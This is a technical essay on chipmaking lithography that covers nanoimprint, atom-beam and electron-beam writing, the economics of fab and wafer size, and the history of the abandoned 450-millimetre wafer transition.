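Canon, the Japanese camera and equipment maker, launched a nanoimprint machine for chipmakers in October 2023 and claims it can print lines 14 nanometres wide. In 2024 it shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin. The claimed line width is close to that of a standard EUV scanner, but research use doesn't show that the machine is ready to produce leading-edge processors.

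Most of the problems with imprinting arise because the mould touches the wafer. A particle under the mould can damage it, and the machine then prints the same defect in every field until someone replaces the mould. Pressing and peeling also stretch the mould slightly, which makes it harder to align each layer with the previous one. Memory chips can tolerate some defects because they have spare cells to replace faulty ones. Processors have spare cores and memory too, but a broken wire elsewhere can ruin the die.

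The Chinese company Prinano uses nanoimprint for simpler products. It says it has made photonic chips on 8-inch wafers without conventional optical lithography and cut costs by 90% (Uko, 2026, *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). Photonic chips carry light through channels usually hundreds of nanometres wide and need few layers. If the cost figure holds up, Prinano's result is evidence that nanoimprint can replace older scanners for such chips, but it doesn't show that the method can align the dozens of fine layers in an AI processor.

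### Atom beams

Lace Lithography, a Norwegian and Spanish company, wants to print chip patterns with atoms instead of light. Atoms behave partly as waves, and their wavelengths are much shorter than that of EUV light, so they can in principle form much finer patterns. Lace gives the atoms extra energy before they reach the wafer. When they hit the surface, they release that energy and change the resist.

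Atoms can't pass through a solid plate, so the mask has to be a thin sheet with holes in it. The atom waves spread out from the holes and overlap, and the pattern they form on the wafer can look very different from the arrangement of the holes. Designing a mask therefore means working backwards from the desired circuit to a set of holes that will produce it. Physicist Bodil Holst struggled with this calculation for years, and her co-founder Adrià Salvador Palau uses AI to design the masks.

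The method uses neutral atoms, which don't repel one another as electrons in a beam do. The atoms stop at the surface, so they shouldn't damage the transistors underneath, but they also change only the top of the resist, and the fab needs some way to transfer that shallow pattern into the film below. Salvador says the machine would use about a hundredth as much energy as an EUV scanner, according to El País' *Lace Lithography quiere revolucionar la producción de chips* (2026).

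In April 2026, Lace had about 50 employees, had just raised $40 million, and had no revenue yet from selling machines. It had presented early results with imec, a Belgian chip research institute, that February. It hopes to install its tools in a pilot fab in early 2027 and to see volume production from 2030. Going from pilot to volume production in three years would be extraordinarily fast for a new kind of lithography.

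### Alignment, random defects and the other machines

Each layer of a chip has to be printed sharply, and up to 100 layers have to line up. Patel and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the alignment error should be at most a tenth of the feature size, or about 1.2 nanometres for Substrate's 12-nanometre features. Substrate's error is 1.6 nanometres, which is too large by this rule, and it isn't clear whether the figure still holds when two different machines print the two layers. If it doesn't, each wafer in a fab with many machines has to wait for the machine that printed its previous layer. Even small vibrations can spoil the prints, and in early 2024 Substrate had to adjust its air conditioning to stop them, according to IO+'s *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC*.

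X-rays also make random defects worse. Light arrives in packets called photons, which carry more energy at shorter wavelengths. An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, and a photon at 6.5 nanometres carries about 190. For the same total energy, fewer photons reach each feature, so their number varies more relative to the average. For an average of N photons, this relative variation is roughly 1 ÷ √N.

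Suppose the fab delivers 50 millijoules per square centimetre, an illustrative dose, to a contact hole 12 nanometres square:

| Wavelength | Photons reaching the hole | Typical fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 nm | 4,900 | 1.4% |
| 6.5 nm | 2,400 | 2.1% |
| 2 nm | 720 | 3.7% |

The resist absorbs only some of these photons, so the real fluctuations are larger. They matter because a processor has billions of such holes, and failing to print even one can ruin the die. Doubling the dose would restore the photon count at 6.5 nanometres, but each exposure would take twice as long unless the source were twice as bright.

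Two more problems come from the energy of each photon. When the resist absorbs a photon, it releases electrons that travel a short distance before they chemically change the resist, which blurs the pattern. The blur grows with photon energy, so shortening the wavelength eventually stops producing finer lines. X-rays can also pass through the resist and damage the thin insulating layers in the transistors below.

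Better lithography removes some work from other machines. If Intel manages to replace three exposures with one, it would also eliminate many of the 40 or more steps around them, which would shorten the cycle time and save money. But fabs sometimes choose multi-patterning for its quality. In one common version, the thickness of a deposited film sets the width of each line, and engineers can control that thickness more precisely than the edge of a resist pattern. Fabs also have to etch deep, narrow trenches and remove one material without harming its neighbour, which are difficult problems that no scanner can solve. Hutcheson wrote that Substrate had developed "part of a process step among thousands".

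The remaining work could take as long as it did for EUV, which took 12 years to go from the first demonstration machine in 2006 to mass production in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware. Automated engineers might design parts and analyse failures much faster than ASML's people did. But they would still have to run wafers through a full process to find its rare defects, and each run can take months.

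### What cheaper lithography would do to fab size

The example fab with 50 rarely used types of machine shows how a new lithography machine would affect small fabs. Its costs include only the purchase price of the machines, spread over five years. In the table, a "small scanner" has a tenth of the price and throughput of today's scanners, and "small other machines" are versions of the 50 rarely used types with a tenth of their price and throughput.

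| | Cost per wafer at 2,000 a month | Cost per wafer at 20,000 a month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's scanner, $200 million | $6,333 | $2,067 | 3.1 |
| Equally fast scanner, $40 million | $5,000 | $1,133 | 4.4 |
| Small scanner, $20 million | $5,833 | $2,017 | 2.9 |
| Today's scanner, small other machines | $2,583 | $1,942 | 1.3 |
| Small scanner, small other machines | $2,083 | $1,892 | 1.1 |

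A fast scanner at Substrate's price makes both fabs cheaper but puts the small one at a greater relative disadvantage. The small fab saves $1,333 per wafer, or 21% of its cost, while the larger one saves $934, or 45%. Shrinking the scanner alone barely helps the small fab, because most of its extra cost comes from the other 50 machines. Shrinking those helps far more, even if the fab keeps today's scanner. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern will hold for any fab with many kinds of large, mostly idle machines.

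Cheap scanners would still help small fabs if the scanners were also plentiful, because a small fab could then leave scanner capacity idle without reducing the total number of chips produced. The only loss from an idle scanner would be its purchase price.

xLight's design favours very large fabs. One of its lasers is meant to feed up to 20 scanners, enough for about 60,000 wafer starts a month, or three standard modules. A 2,000-wafer fab would use only a small part of the laser's output, and in a large fab a single fault could stop all 20 scanners unless there was a spare. Substrate would face the same pressure if its accelerator is as large as Patel and colleagues suggest, and its Texas application fits that reading. Inversion's compact source would avoid the problem, but it would mainly make an ordinary fab cheaper or more productive.

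Nanoimprint suits a small fab best because its machines are simpler and an owner could add them in small steps as demand grew. The moulds would then become the expensive part, because a fab that makes few wafers of each design has to spread the cost of a full set over those few. Lace's machine might also suit small fabs if it turns out to be cheap, but its effect on fab size will depend on how many wafers it can print in an hour, which Lace has yet to demonstrate in a fab.

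## Wafer size and the abandoned move to 450 millimetres

Chipmakers have repeatedly moved to larger wafers to cut costs. The standard diameter grew from 150 millimetres to 200 and then to 300, and in 2008 the largest companies agreed to aim for 450. They gave up at the end of 2016. The failure might suggest that larger wafers don't always make chips cheaper, which would help the case for small fabs such as InchFab, which uses 100-millimetre wafers, and Minimal Fab, which uses half-inch ones. Whether a larger wafer makes chips cheaper depends on how much of the work takes longer on it.

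### Area and edges

A wafer's area grows with the square of its diameter, so a 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. It also wastes a smaller share of that area at the rim, where rectangular dies don't fit inside the circle. A common approximation is

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second estimates how many dies the rim cuts off.

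For a die at the scanner's limit of 858 square millimetres, the formula gives about 60 dies on a 300-millimetre wafer (82 minus 23) and 151 on a 450-millimetre wafer (185 minus 34). The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area but holds 2.5 times as many dies. For a die of 100 square millimetres, it holds only 2.3 times as many. Makers of large AI processors would therefore gain more from a larger wafer than most chipmakers would.

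Large dies would also lose more than small ones from a move to smaller wafers. A 100-millimetre wafer has a ninth of the area of a 300-millimetre wafer but fits only about five dies at the reticle limit, a twelfth as many. Splitting the processor into smaller dies would avoid much of this loss.

### Which steps get cheaper

Machines that deposit films, etch or heat usually treat a wafer's whole surface at once, so a larger chamber can in principle etch a 450-millimetre wafer as quickly as a smaller one etches a 300-millimetre wafer. Chipmakers expected the larger machine to cost only 20 to 30% more.

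A scanner prints one field at a time:

time per wafer = loading and alignment + number of fields × time per field

A 450-millimetre wafer has at least 2.25 times as many fields to expose as a 300-millimetre wafer, so the larger wafer saves time only on loading and alignment. More exposures slow a scanner even when the wafer stays the same size. Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* (2026) reports that ASML's high-NA scanner normally processes 175 wafers an hour, but only 125 if it has to print each large die as two half-fields.

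In 2008, SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials, published a study of the economics of 450-millimetre wafers. As Singer reported in Solid State Technology, the study challenged a model from ISMI, a research group backed by chipmakers. ISMI assumed that every 450-millimetre machine would process as many wafers an hour as its 300-millimetre equivalent, which gives 2.31 times the output once the smaller edge loss is included. SEMI accepted a similar gain for machines that treat the whole wafer at once. It calculated an average of only 1.24 times the output for "beam tools", which work through the wafer area by area and include scanners, ion implanters and many inspection machines. A gain of 1.24 would fit a machine that spends about a third of its time on loading and alignment.

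If a 450-millimetre machine costs 1.3 times as much, its cost per unit of output changes as follows:

- For a machine that treats the whole wafer, it falls by 44%, because 1.3 ÷ 2.31 is 0.56.
- For a beam tool, it rises by 5%, because 1.3 ÷ 1.24 is 1.05.

These figures show how the saving depends on lithography. Suppose that 20% of a wafer's cost is for silicon, chemicals and other materials whose cost per square centimetre stays the same. Lithography makes up a share L of the cost, and machines that treat the whole wafer make up the rest. The new cost per square centimetre, as a fraction of the old one, is then

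0.2 + 1.05 × L + 0.56 × (0.8 − L)

| Lithography's share of wafer cost | Fall in cost per square centimetre |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 50% | 11% |

Each ten-percentage-point increase in lithography's share reduces the saving by about five points. The example slightly overstates the saving from large wafers because it leaves out inspection and implantation. Lithography's share has probably risen since the industry debated the move. ASML's 2013 annual report gives an average price of €27.4 million for a new machine, about a tenth of what an EUV scanner costs today.

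Jones (2010), in *Setting the record straight on 450mm vs. 300mm*, got similar results with a much more detailed cost model. He runs IC Knowledge, which sells the model. In his simulation of a 22-nanometre process for 2015, moving to 450-millimetre wafers cut the cost per unit of area by 29% if every machine kept its speed, and by 14% with SEMI's figures for beam tools. He assumed that blank 450-millimetre wafers would at first cost five times as much per unit of area as 300-millimetre ones. The savings could grow to 37% and 22% as the larger blanks became cheaper.

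SEMI found "very little if any benefit" when it ran ISMI's model with its own figures for machine output, materials and construction. It had an interest in that answer, and the analysis of beam tools came from ASML, KLA-Tencor and Axcelis, which make them. Jones complained that the study didn't give enough detail for anyone to check its machine speeds, but he agreed that speed was a critical assumption. The chipmakers' assumption that scanners would process as many of the larger wafers an hour is hard to defend. A saving of 10 to 20% seems most plausible for a process that uses a lot of lithography.

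### What earlier transitions delivered

In a 2012 statement, Intel claimed that each past move to a larger wafer had cut the cost of a die by 30 to 40%, and it expected the same from 450 millimetres. John Ellis, who presented SEMI's study, disputed this history. He cited a 1998 paper by Dan Seligson of Intel, whose like-for-like comparison found no reduction in die cost from the move to 200 millimetres.

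Ellis accepted that costs fell during the move to 300 millimetres but credited most of the drop to other changes made at the same time. Fabs began to carry wafers automatically in sealed pods, machines became faster and smaller, and engineers improved process control. The pods cut the cost of cleanroom space from about $6,000 to $3,500 per square foot. *What Happened To 450mm?* reports that Dave Hemker, chief technology officer of the equipment maker Lam Research, said much the same in 2014. Both men spoke for equipment makers, but the changes they listed are real and don't depend on wafer diameter, so a fab with small wafers could adopt most of them too.

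The move to 300 millimetres was also slow. In 2002, 38.2% of the money chipmakers spent on equipment went on machines for 300-millimetre wafers, but only 1.4% of the wafers they processed were that size, according to Silicon Semiconductor. In 2008, the new size accounted for 92.1% of equipment purchases but only 37.4% of wafers. Some of the delay came from old fabs that stayed in use, so these figures don't show how fast a determined industry could switch. But they suggest that a new wafer size would be a poor way to add AI chips within a few years.

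### The campaign for 450 millimetres

Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2008 to work towards a transition to 450-millimetre wafers starting in 2012 (*Intel, Samsung Electronics, TSMC reach agreement for 450 mm wafer manufacturing transition*, 2008). Their suppliers resisted. Montgomery wrote in *450mm by 2012* (2008) that equipment makers still remembered paying to develop 300-millimetre machines and earning much less from them than they had hoped.

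The new machines would have cost even more to develop. Ellis (2010) estimated $25 billion to $30 billion, as had Jones's firm and VLSI Research. Ellis expected the equipment industry to have about $3.1 billion for research and development in 2010, most of it already committed. At that rate, the new wafer size would have used up the industry's entire research and development budget for at least eight years. The suppliers would also have had to keep improving their 300-millimetre machines, and ASML was still trying to make EUV work.

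The larger machines would then have shrunk the suppliers' market. Hemker told LaPedus and colleagues that he was "investing a whole bunch of money to cut my market size in half". A chipmaker that gets 2.31 times the output from a machine at 1.3 times the price spends 44% less for the same capacity, and the equipment maker loses that revenue unless demand for chips grows.

Ellis argued that even a large saving would matter little to chip buyers. Wafer processing made up about 15% of the price of a 22-nanometre microprocessor, so making it 30% cheaper would cut the price by at most 5%. The same argument applies to AI accelerators, since memory accounts for most of their component cost.

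SEMI also expected wafers to spend 50% longer in the fab. If a scanner takes nearly twice as long on each wafer, the other wafers in the batch wait longer. A company trying to raise its yield quickly would also wait longer for the results of each experiment, and that delay could cost it more money than cheaper wafers would save.

In 2011, Intel, IBM, GlobalFoundries, TSMC and Samsung pledged to invest more than $4.8 billion in a development centre in Albany, New York, according to Electronics Weekly's *450mm Focus Goes West*. Their partnership, the Global 450 Consortium (G450C), gave equipment makers 450-millimetre test wafers and a place to try out their machines. A 2013 G450C briefing described its aim as sharing the cost and risk. In 2012, Intel announced that it would put about €3.3 billion into ASML, including €2.5 billion for shares. ASML used money from customers for its work on both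 450-millimetre scanners and EUV.

In 2014 the consortium showed the first fully patterned 450-millimetre wafers, according to SUNY Poly's *World's First Fully Patterned 450mm Wafers Unveiled at SEMICON West*. Nikon had printed them with an immersion scanner, which uses longer-wavelength light than EUV.

### Why the companies stopped

By then the plan was already losing support. The fullest account comes from Shang-Yi Chiang, then TSMC's head of research, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). He described larger wafers as a way for big companies to squeeze out small ones. Once equipment makers build their newest technology only for the larger size, a company that doesn't need so much capacity has to buy the larger equipment anyway or fall behind.

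This had suited TSMC when its main rivals were smaller. By 2013 it was competing with Intel and Samsung, both larger. Chiang told TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, that TSMC had 6,000 research engineers and guessed that Intel had 8,000. If each company assigned 3,000 to the new wafer, TSMC would have 3,000 left to develop new processes and Intel would have 5,000.

Chang sent him to ask equipment makers for their views. Applied Materials, KLA-Tencor and Lam all opposed the larger wafer. ASML told TSMC that the larger wafer would save nothing on lithography because the scanner still had to expose every field. Chang held at least ten meetings before deciding to withdraw. To avoid seeming short-sighted, TSMC said only that advanced technology was its priority.

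Chiang delivered that message in July 2013, at a private meeting that ASML had arranged with Intel and Samsung in San Francisco. By his account, Intel's manufacturing chief walked out, Intel announced the same priority the next day, and that ended the move to 450 millimetres. The move ended less suddenly than he remembered, since LaPedus and colleagues found in 2014 that Intel still supported the idea but agreed that it was on hold until the end of the decade, and that TSMC was still interested. According to Xebec, Intel reportedly retreated that year because its fabs were underused and a building at its Fab 42 site was empty.

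ASML stopped work soon after the meeting. SemiAccurate's *ASML stops 450mm dead* discussed the news in December 2013. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK*, a company spokesperson said ASML had only paused development until customers' demand and timing became clear, and would put the improvements that didn't depend on wafer size into its 300-millimetre scanners.

The memory makers' refusal may have mattered just as much. Their very large fabs should have given them the most to gain from the move, but Hemker reported that they were telling Lam they would never adopt 450 millimetres. He called this "almost the deal breaker". If only logic makers had moved, equipment makers would have had to develop separate machines for memory and logic.

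van Gerven, in *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel*, concludes from Chiang's interview that competition killed the project, and neither its cost nor the work on EUV did. Chiang is a single witness speaking nine years later, but he was in the room, and ASML's pause fits his account. The explanations also overlap. TSMC feared Intel because the new wafer would take thousands of engineers away from other work, and it would have had little to fear from a cheap and easy transition.

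G450C shut down at the end of 2016. Its members called the programme a success but decided the timing was wrong for a second phase (DVHardware, *Foundries no longer keen to switch to 450mm wafers*, 2017). Hutcheson said 450 millimetres was "probably dead for another five to 10 years" (McGrath, *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon*, 2017).

### Larger masks and panels instead

Nobody appears to have revived the programme since. SEMI (2026) still describes silicon wafers as coming in diameters of up to 300 millimetres. The Korean supplier CMTX grows larger silicon crystals, of about 600 millimetres, but uses them to make parts for etching machines (Wang, 2026, *CMTX develops 590mm single-crystal silicon ground ring for chip etching*).

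TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which once wanted larger wafers, are now working with ASML on a photomask of 6 by 12 inches, twice the current size, according to Shilov (2026), in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML*. A high-NA scanner could then print a full-size die in one exposure. Going from 125 wafers an hour back to 175 would raise the scanner's output of large dies by 40%, compared with the 24% that SEMI expected beam tools to gain from a 450-millimetre wafer. The larger mask would speed up exposure, the step that a larger wafer helps least. But it needs new equipment for making, inspecting and handling masks, and the change may take years.

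Packaging companies are also moving to larger formats, using rectangular panels, which waste less space than round wafers. VnEconomy's *Wafer bán dẫn chuyển sang hình vuông?* reports that a 300-millimetre wafer holds about eight packages of 84 by 54 millimetres. A square panel 310 millimetres wide holds 15, nearly twice as many on 36% more area, and a panel of 510 by 515 millimetres holds 54. Larger panels warp more easily, and a single fault can ruin dozens of expensive packages. If Lam and others solve these problems, panels could raise AI chip output whenever packaging is what limits it.

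### The case for small wafers

None of this shows that a smaller wafer would be cheaper than a 300-millimetre one. Even with SEMI's figures for beam tools, chips are cheaper on 450-millimetre wafers in Jones's model. The companies stopped because the transition was expensive and they couldn't agree on who should pay for it. A company that wanted to run a leading-edge process on small wafers would face the same problem, since it would need a complete set of new machines.

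Small wafers raise costs least in lithography, where the work depends mostly on area, and more in steps that treat a whole wafer at once. If a chamber takes as long to process a 100-millimetre wafer as a 300-millimetre one, it processes a ninth of the area in that time, so the machine has to cost a ninth as much to keep the cost per square centimetre the same. Planners of the 450-millimetre move assumed that a machine's price rises much more slowly than the wafer's area. If the same relationship held for smaller wafers, a machine for 100-millimetre wafers would cost about half as much as a 300-millimetre one, and each square centimetre would cost 4.4 times as much to process.

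InchFab's machines seem to be much cheaper than that. A $10 million line with 21 tools averages about $480,000 per tool, compared with $10 million for the etching machine in the earlier example. The small tool would cost about 1.7 times as much per unit of area as the large one if it took 12.5 minutes per wafer, and about the same if it took seven. The prices and speeds are rough, and the comparison assumes both machines do equally good work, but it suggests that small wafers could become competitive in some steps.

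To settle the question, a company would have to run the same process on small and 300-millimetre wafers, with both lines full, and publish the cost per square centimetre of working chips. The figures would need to cover labour, repairs, downtime, and the price and measured speed of each machine. An older process would do for a first test, and InchFab could start with the specialised parts it already makes. For AI processors, the test would have to use a leading-edge process, which no small-wafer line can yet run.

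## How fast electron beams can write a wafer

InchFab and Minimal Fab can't print leading-edge patterns, and a small fab that bought an EUV scanner would leave much of its capacity idle. Electron beams might avoid both problems. They need no photomask and can draw finer lines than any scanner. LaPedus reports in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* that one machine from the equipment maker Raith reaches features below 5 nanometres. But electron beams are slow. Engineers have used them for lithography since the 1970s, and throughput has always been the limitation, as de Boer wrote in *Multi e-beam direct write* (2023).

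### How a beam draws a circuit

The machine works in a vacuum because air would scatter the electrons. A source at the top, usually a fine metal tip, emits electrons, and a voltage of 5,000 to 100,000 volts accelerates them down a tube called a column. Magnetic coils or charged plates act as lenses that focus the electrons to a spot a few nanometres wide on the wafer.

Other charged plates steer the spot across a small area. When the beam reaches a place that should stay blank, another pair of plates pushes it sideways into a metal stop, a step called blanking. A stage then moves the next part of the wafer under the beam. Where electrons hit the resist, they break or link its molecules. Developing and etching follow as usual.

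The writing time for one layer depends on how much charge the resist needs and how fast the beam delivers it:

writing time = dose × wafer area × coverage ÷ beam current

The dose is the charge per unit of area, and coverage is the share of the wafer that the beam has to expose. If a resist needs a dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre and the pattern has 50% coverage on a 300-millimetre wafer, which has an area of 707 square centimetres, the beam must deliver about 10,600 microcoulombs. A current of one microampere delivers one microcoulomb a second, so the layer takes about 2.9 hours, not counting loading, alignment and moving the stage.

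A current EUV scanner exposes more than 220 wafers an hour, according to *Walkthrough — Design an EUV Lithography Stepper*, an unsigned technical guide. That is one every 16 seconds, about 650 times as fast.

Slow writing hurts throughput much more than cycle time. A one-microampere beam would take about three days per wafer to write all 25 of a chip's EUV layers, and processing a wafer already takes months. With enough writers to avoid queues, a fab could therefore deliver its first wafers almost as soon as a fab with scanners, but it would need a very large number of writers to deliver many wafers.

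### Why engineers can't just raise the current

Matching the scanner's speed with a single beam would take a current of about 650 microamperes. Electrons repel one another, so the more there are in the column, the more they blur the spot.

At one microampere, about 6 trillion electrons pass down the column every second. A voltage of 50,000 volts accelerates them to about 40% of the speed of light, so they are about 20 micrometres apart, and a column one metre long holds about 50,000 at a time. At 650 microamperes it would hold more than 30 million. The lenses can correct for the average outward push from the electrons' mutual repulsion, but not for the random pushes each electron gets from its neighbours.

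The equipment maker KLA-Tencor ran into this limit when it tried to adapt a machine designed for 45-nanometre lines to 16-nanometre ones. *REBL*, by McCord, Petric and colleagues, reports that the team had to reduce the beam current to keep the blur acceptable, and planned to recover the lost speed by adding columns.

Heat is also a problem. At 50,000 volts, 10,600 microcoulombs deliver about 530 joules to the wafer, enough to warm it by roughly 6°C if no heat escaped. Silicon expands as it warms, and a rise of only a hundredth of a degree widens a 300-millimetre wafer by about 8 nanometres, several times the alignment error that a leading-edge layer can tolerate. A lower voltage reduces the heating, but slower electrons spend longer in the column and have more time to push each other apart.

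### Shot noise and Tennant's relation

A more sensitive resist would need a smaller dose, which would shorten the writing time. But the number of electrons that reach each feature varies at random, just as the number of photons does, a problem known as shot noise. A dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre is only about 1.9 electrons per square nanometre:

| Width of a square feature | Average number of electrons | Typical random variation |
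|---|---|---|
| 20 nm | 750 | 4% |
| 10 nm | 190 | 7% |
| 8 nm | 120 | 9% |
| 5 nm | 47 | 15% |

*Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* works out how many electrons are enough. Suppose a spot fails to print if it receives less than half the average number of chemical events, and that the fab can accept one failure in a billion. A shortfall that rare is about six standard deviations below the average. The standard deviation is the square root of the average, N, so half of N must equal 6√N, which gives N = 144.

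If each electron causes one event, the 10-nanometre square passes this test but the 8-nanometre one doesn't. A 5-nanometre square would need about three times the dose, which would raise the writing time to nine hours. Real electrons can cause several events or none, so the exact threshold depends on the resist. A processor with hundreds of billions of transistors also needs a failure rate lower than one in a billion, and a rate of one in a trillion would require about 200 events.

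In the 1990s Donald Tennant compared many ways of writing small patterns and found a steep relation between resolution and speed. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* gives it as

area written per second = k × R⁵

where R is the width of the smallest feature and k was about 4.3 per cubic nanometre per second in 1995. Halving the feature width makes writing 32 times slower. At the 1995 value of k, a 300-millimetre wafer would take 19 days with 100-nanometre features and about 5,200 years with 10-nanometre ones. Machines have improved enormously since then, so these times are only a measure of how steep the relation is.

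Two of the five powers come from geometry, because halving the width of a spot means writing four times as many spots. *Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* attributes the other three to shot noise. The resist has to get thinner as features get narrower, so a spot half as wide has an eighth of the volume. The beam still has to cause the same number of events in that volume, which takes eight times as long at the same intensity.

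Using many beams increases the total current, but the relation still holds for each new generation of features. It did not apply to older optical scanners because they print a whole field at once and had bright light sources. EUV sources are much weaker, so the relation has applied to EUV scanners from the start. By the same reasoning, a high-NA scanner that prints features 0.6 times as wide needs a source 4.6 times as bright to keep its speed. Finer features will therefore slow both electron-beam writers and EUV scanners, and may not widen the speed gap between them much further.

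### Sending the pattern to the beams

A maskless writer has to receive the pattern as data, whereas a scanner gets it all at once from the photomask. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 2.8 million billion spots if the pattern is a grid of spots 5 nanometres wide. Writing one wafer an hour at one bit per spot requires a data rate of 0.8 terabits a second.

A machine also needs to vary the exposure of each spot so that it can place an edge between two grid points. With five bits per spot, the rate rises to about 4 terabits a second, and matching a scanner's 220 wafers an hour would take more than 860 terabits a second. David Lam, who founded the electron-beam company Multibeam, gave a higher estimate in an interview published by Inknowvation. He said that even five to ten wafers an hour would require about 10 terabytes (80 terabits) a second, which he called impossible at the time.

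For comparison, SPIE's *A multibeam mask writer for nodes of 11nm or less* describes a photomask writer designed for a data rate of 0.12 terabits a second. At one bit per spot, it would take about six and a half hours to receive the data for one wafer.

This barrier is now much lower. The largest network switch chips carry about 100 terabits a second. The dies on a wafer are usually identical, so a writer can load the pattern for one die and reuse it, as McCord and colleagues planned to do. The hard part is getting the data to thousands of tiny switches inside a vacuum, millions of times a second, without errors.

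### Mapper

Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company founded in 2000, tried to solve the problem of beam current by using thousands of weak beams. A plate with holes split the electrons from one source into separate beams, and an array of tiny lenses focused each one. Laser light carried the pattern to light sensors on a chip, which switched the beams on and off. Each beam covered a strip 2 micrometres wide.

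Mapper's FLX-1200 machine had 1,326 beams, each split into about 49 finer ones. The company designed it to write one wafer an hour at the 28-nanometre generation, but its engineers measured about half that speed. Wenxuecity (2024), a Chinese-language news site, reports that TSMC tried a Mapper machine and gave up on it because it was too slow.

Mapper wanted to increase the number of beams to 13,260 and the speed to ten wafers an hour, then combine ten machines into a cluster that could write 100 an hour. The plan looks physically reasonable, because at the dose used above, ten wafers an hour takes a total current of about 29 microamperes, or only 2.2 nanoamperes per beam. The company never delivered such a machine. According to a post on the technology site Habr, a court declared it bankrupt on 28 December 2018, after its investors stopped funding it.

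ASML then bought Mapper's patents and hired many of its engineers. ASML's chief executive acknowledged in Innovation Origins' *ASML rescues Mapper Delft for further innovation in the Netherlands* that ASML used electron beams for a different purpose. Not all of Mapper's staff continued to work on electron beams.

### REBL

KLA-Tencor's Reflective Electron Beam Lithography (REBL) machine used a chip as a mirror for electrons. TSMC worked on the design, and Burn Lin, then a vice president there, explained it in SPIE's *Multiple-electron-beam direct-write comes of age*. Lenses slow the electrons almost to a stop just above the chip, which is covered with tiny metal pads. A pad at about −2 volts pushes the electrons back, and a pad at almost zero volts absorbs them. The reflected electrons speed up again and carry the pattern to the wafer.

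An ordinary chip can easily switch two volts, so REBL could control more than a million pads at once. The pattern scrolled across the pads as the wafer moved, and many pads exposed each spot, one after another. In the version described in *Optical lithography with and without NGL for single-digit nanometer nodes* (2015), one dead pad would have changed a spot's exposure by only 1/256.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-beam Sees The Light* reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent more than $100 million on REBL. The agency aimed for five to seven wafers an hour with 45-nanometre lines. A commercial machine would have to work in volume production at 16 nanometres, according to Petric, Bevis and colleagues in *REBL*. KLA-Tencor aimed to reach 100 wafers an hour in the longer term.

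*Reflective electron-beam lithography* reports that the team built an early test machine and used it to print TSMC's test patterns at 45 nanometres. Several sources later told Semiconductor Engineering that KLA-Tencor was leaving the field to focus on inspection machines. The company declined to comment.

The last version of the design, which might have been competitive, had 108 columns of 1.5 microamperes each. According to the 2015 paper, it was expected to write more than 85 wafers an hour for layers of small holes. Lines cover more of the wafer than holes do, and if half the wafer had to be exposed at 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the same total current of 162 microamperes would write about 55 an hour. Lin estimated that a column would cost several hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000 to $500,000 each, 108 columns would cost $32 million to $54 million. That is well below the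 price of an EUV scanner, but it leaves out the stages, vacuum systems and electronics. The imaging results were simulations, and a supplier's estimate for a machine that doesn't exist is usually optimistic.

Reliability would have been another difficulty. If each of the 108 columns had worked 99% of the time and failed independently, all of them would have been working at once only about a third of the time. The machine would have needed spare columns or a way to keep running without the broken ones.

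### Multibeam

Multibeam, which Lam founded in California in 2010, sells machines for work that doesn't need EUV. Its new MBX system can have about 18 small single-beam columns, which write different parts of the wafer at the same time and keep writing while the stage moves. The columns use 5,000 volts, so more of each electron's energy goes into the resist and less into heating the wafer.

LaPedus reports that the MBX draws features down to about 30 nanometres, compared with 80 for the previous model, and that it is ten times as productive as a single-beam machine. Multibeam's engineers had claimed a factor of 100 in Chip Scale Review (2024). The two figures are presumably based on different single-beam machines, and neither can be converted into wafers an hour.

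Multibeam delivered its first production machine in 2024, to the American chipmaker SkyWater. In July 2026, Multibeam (2026) announced an order from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, where Burn Lin now works. Multibeam expects to ship that machine in 2027, and the university plans to use it for research and for joint projects with Taiwanese chipmakers.

Multibeam has also raised $31 million from investors including Lam Capital, according to Converge Digest's *Multibeam Raises $31M for its Expand E-Beam Lithography*. The US Commerce Department may give it up to $140 million in return for a minority stake, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, but the department still has to approve the final award.

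That money is for advanced packaging, where electron beams seem most likely to help AI in the next few years. The base that connects the chips in an accelerator can be larger than a scanner's field, so a scanner has to join several exposures together, while an electron beam can write across the whole wafer.

The wiring on this base is also much coarser than a processor's. A square one micrometre wide would receive almost 2 million electrons at the dose above, so shot noise hardly matters and the fab can use a more sensitive resist. At a tenth of the dose, a writer delivering one microampere would write a layer in 18 minutes. About 28 such writers, running nonstop, could write one layer on each of the 70,000 wafers a month that TSMC's CoWoS lines could process at the end of 2025. Ordinary scanners already print most of this wiring quickly, so the writers would need another advantage, such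 as denser connections or faster design changes. Multibeam (2026) says it wants to offer both.

### How many writers would replace a scanner

The table compares electron-beam writers to an EUV scanner that exposes 220 wafers an hour and costs $235 million. The break-even price is the most a fab could pay for each writer without spending more than the scanner costs.

| Writer | Wafers an hour | Writers needed | Break-even price |
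|---|---|---|---|
| One column at 1 microampere | 0.34 | 650 | $360,000 |
| Mapper's FLX-1200, at its design speed | 1 | 220 | $1.1 million |
| Mapper's planned 13,260-beam machine | 10 | 22 | $10.7 million |
| REBL's planned 108-column system | 85 | 2.6 | $91 million |

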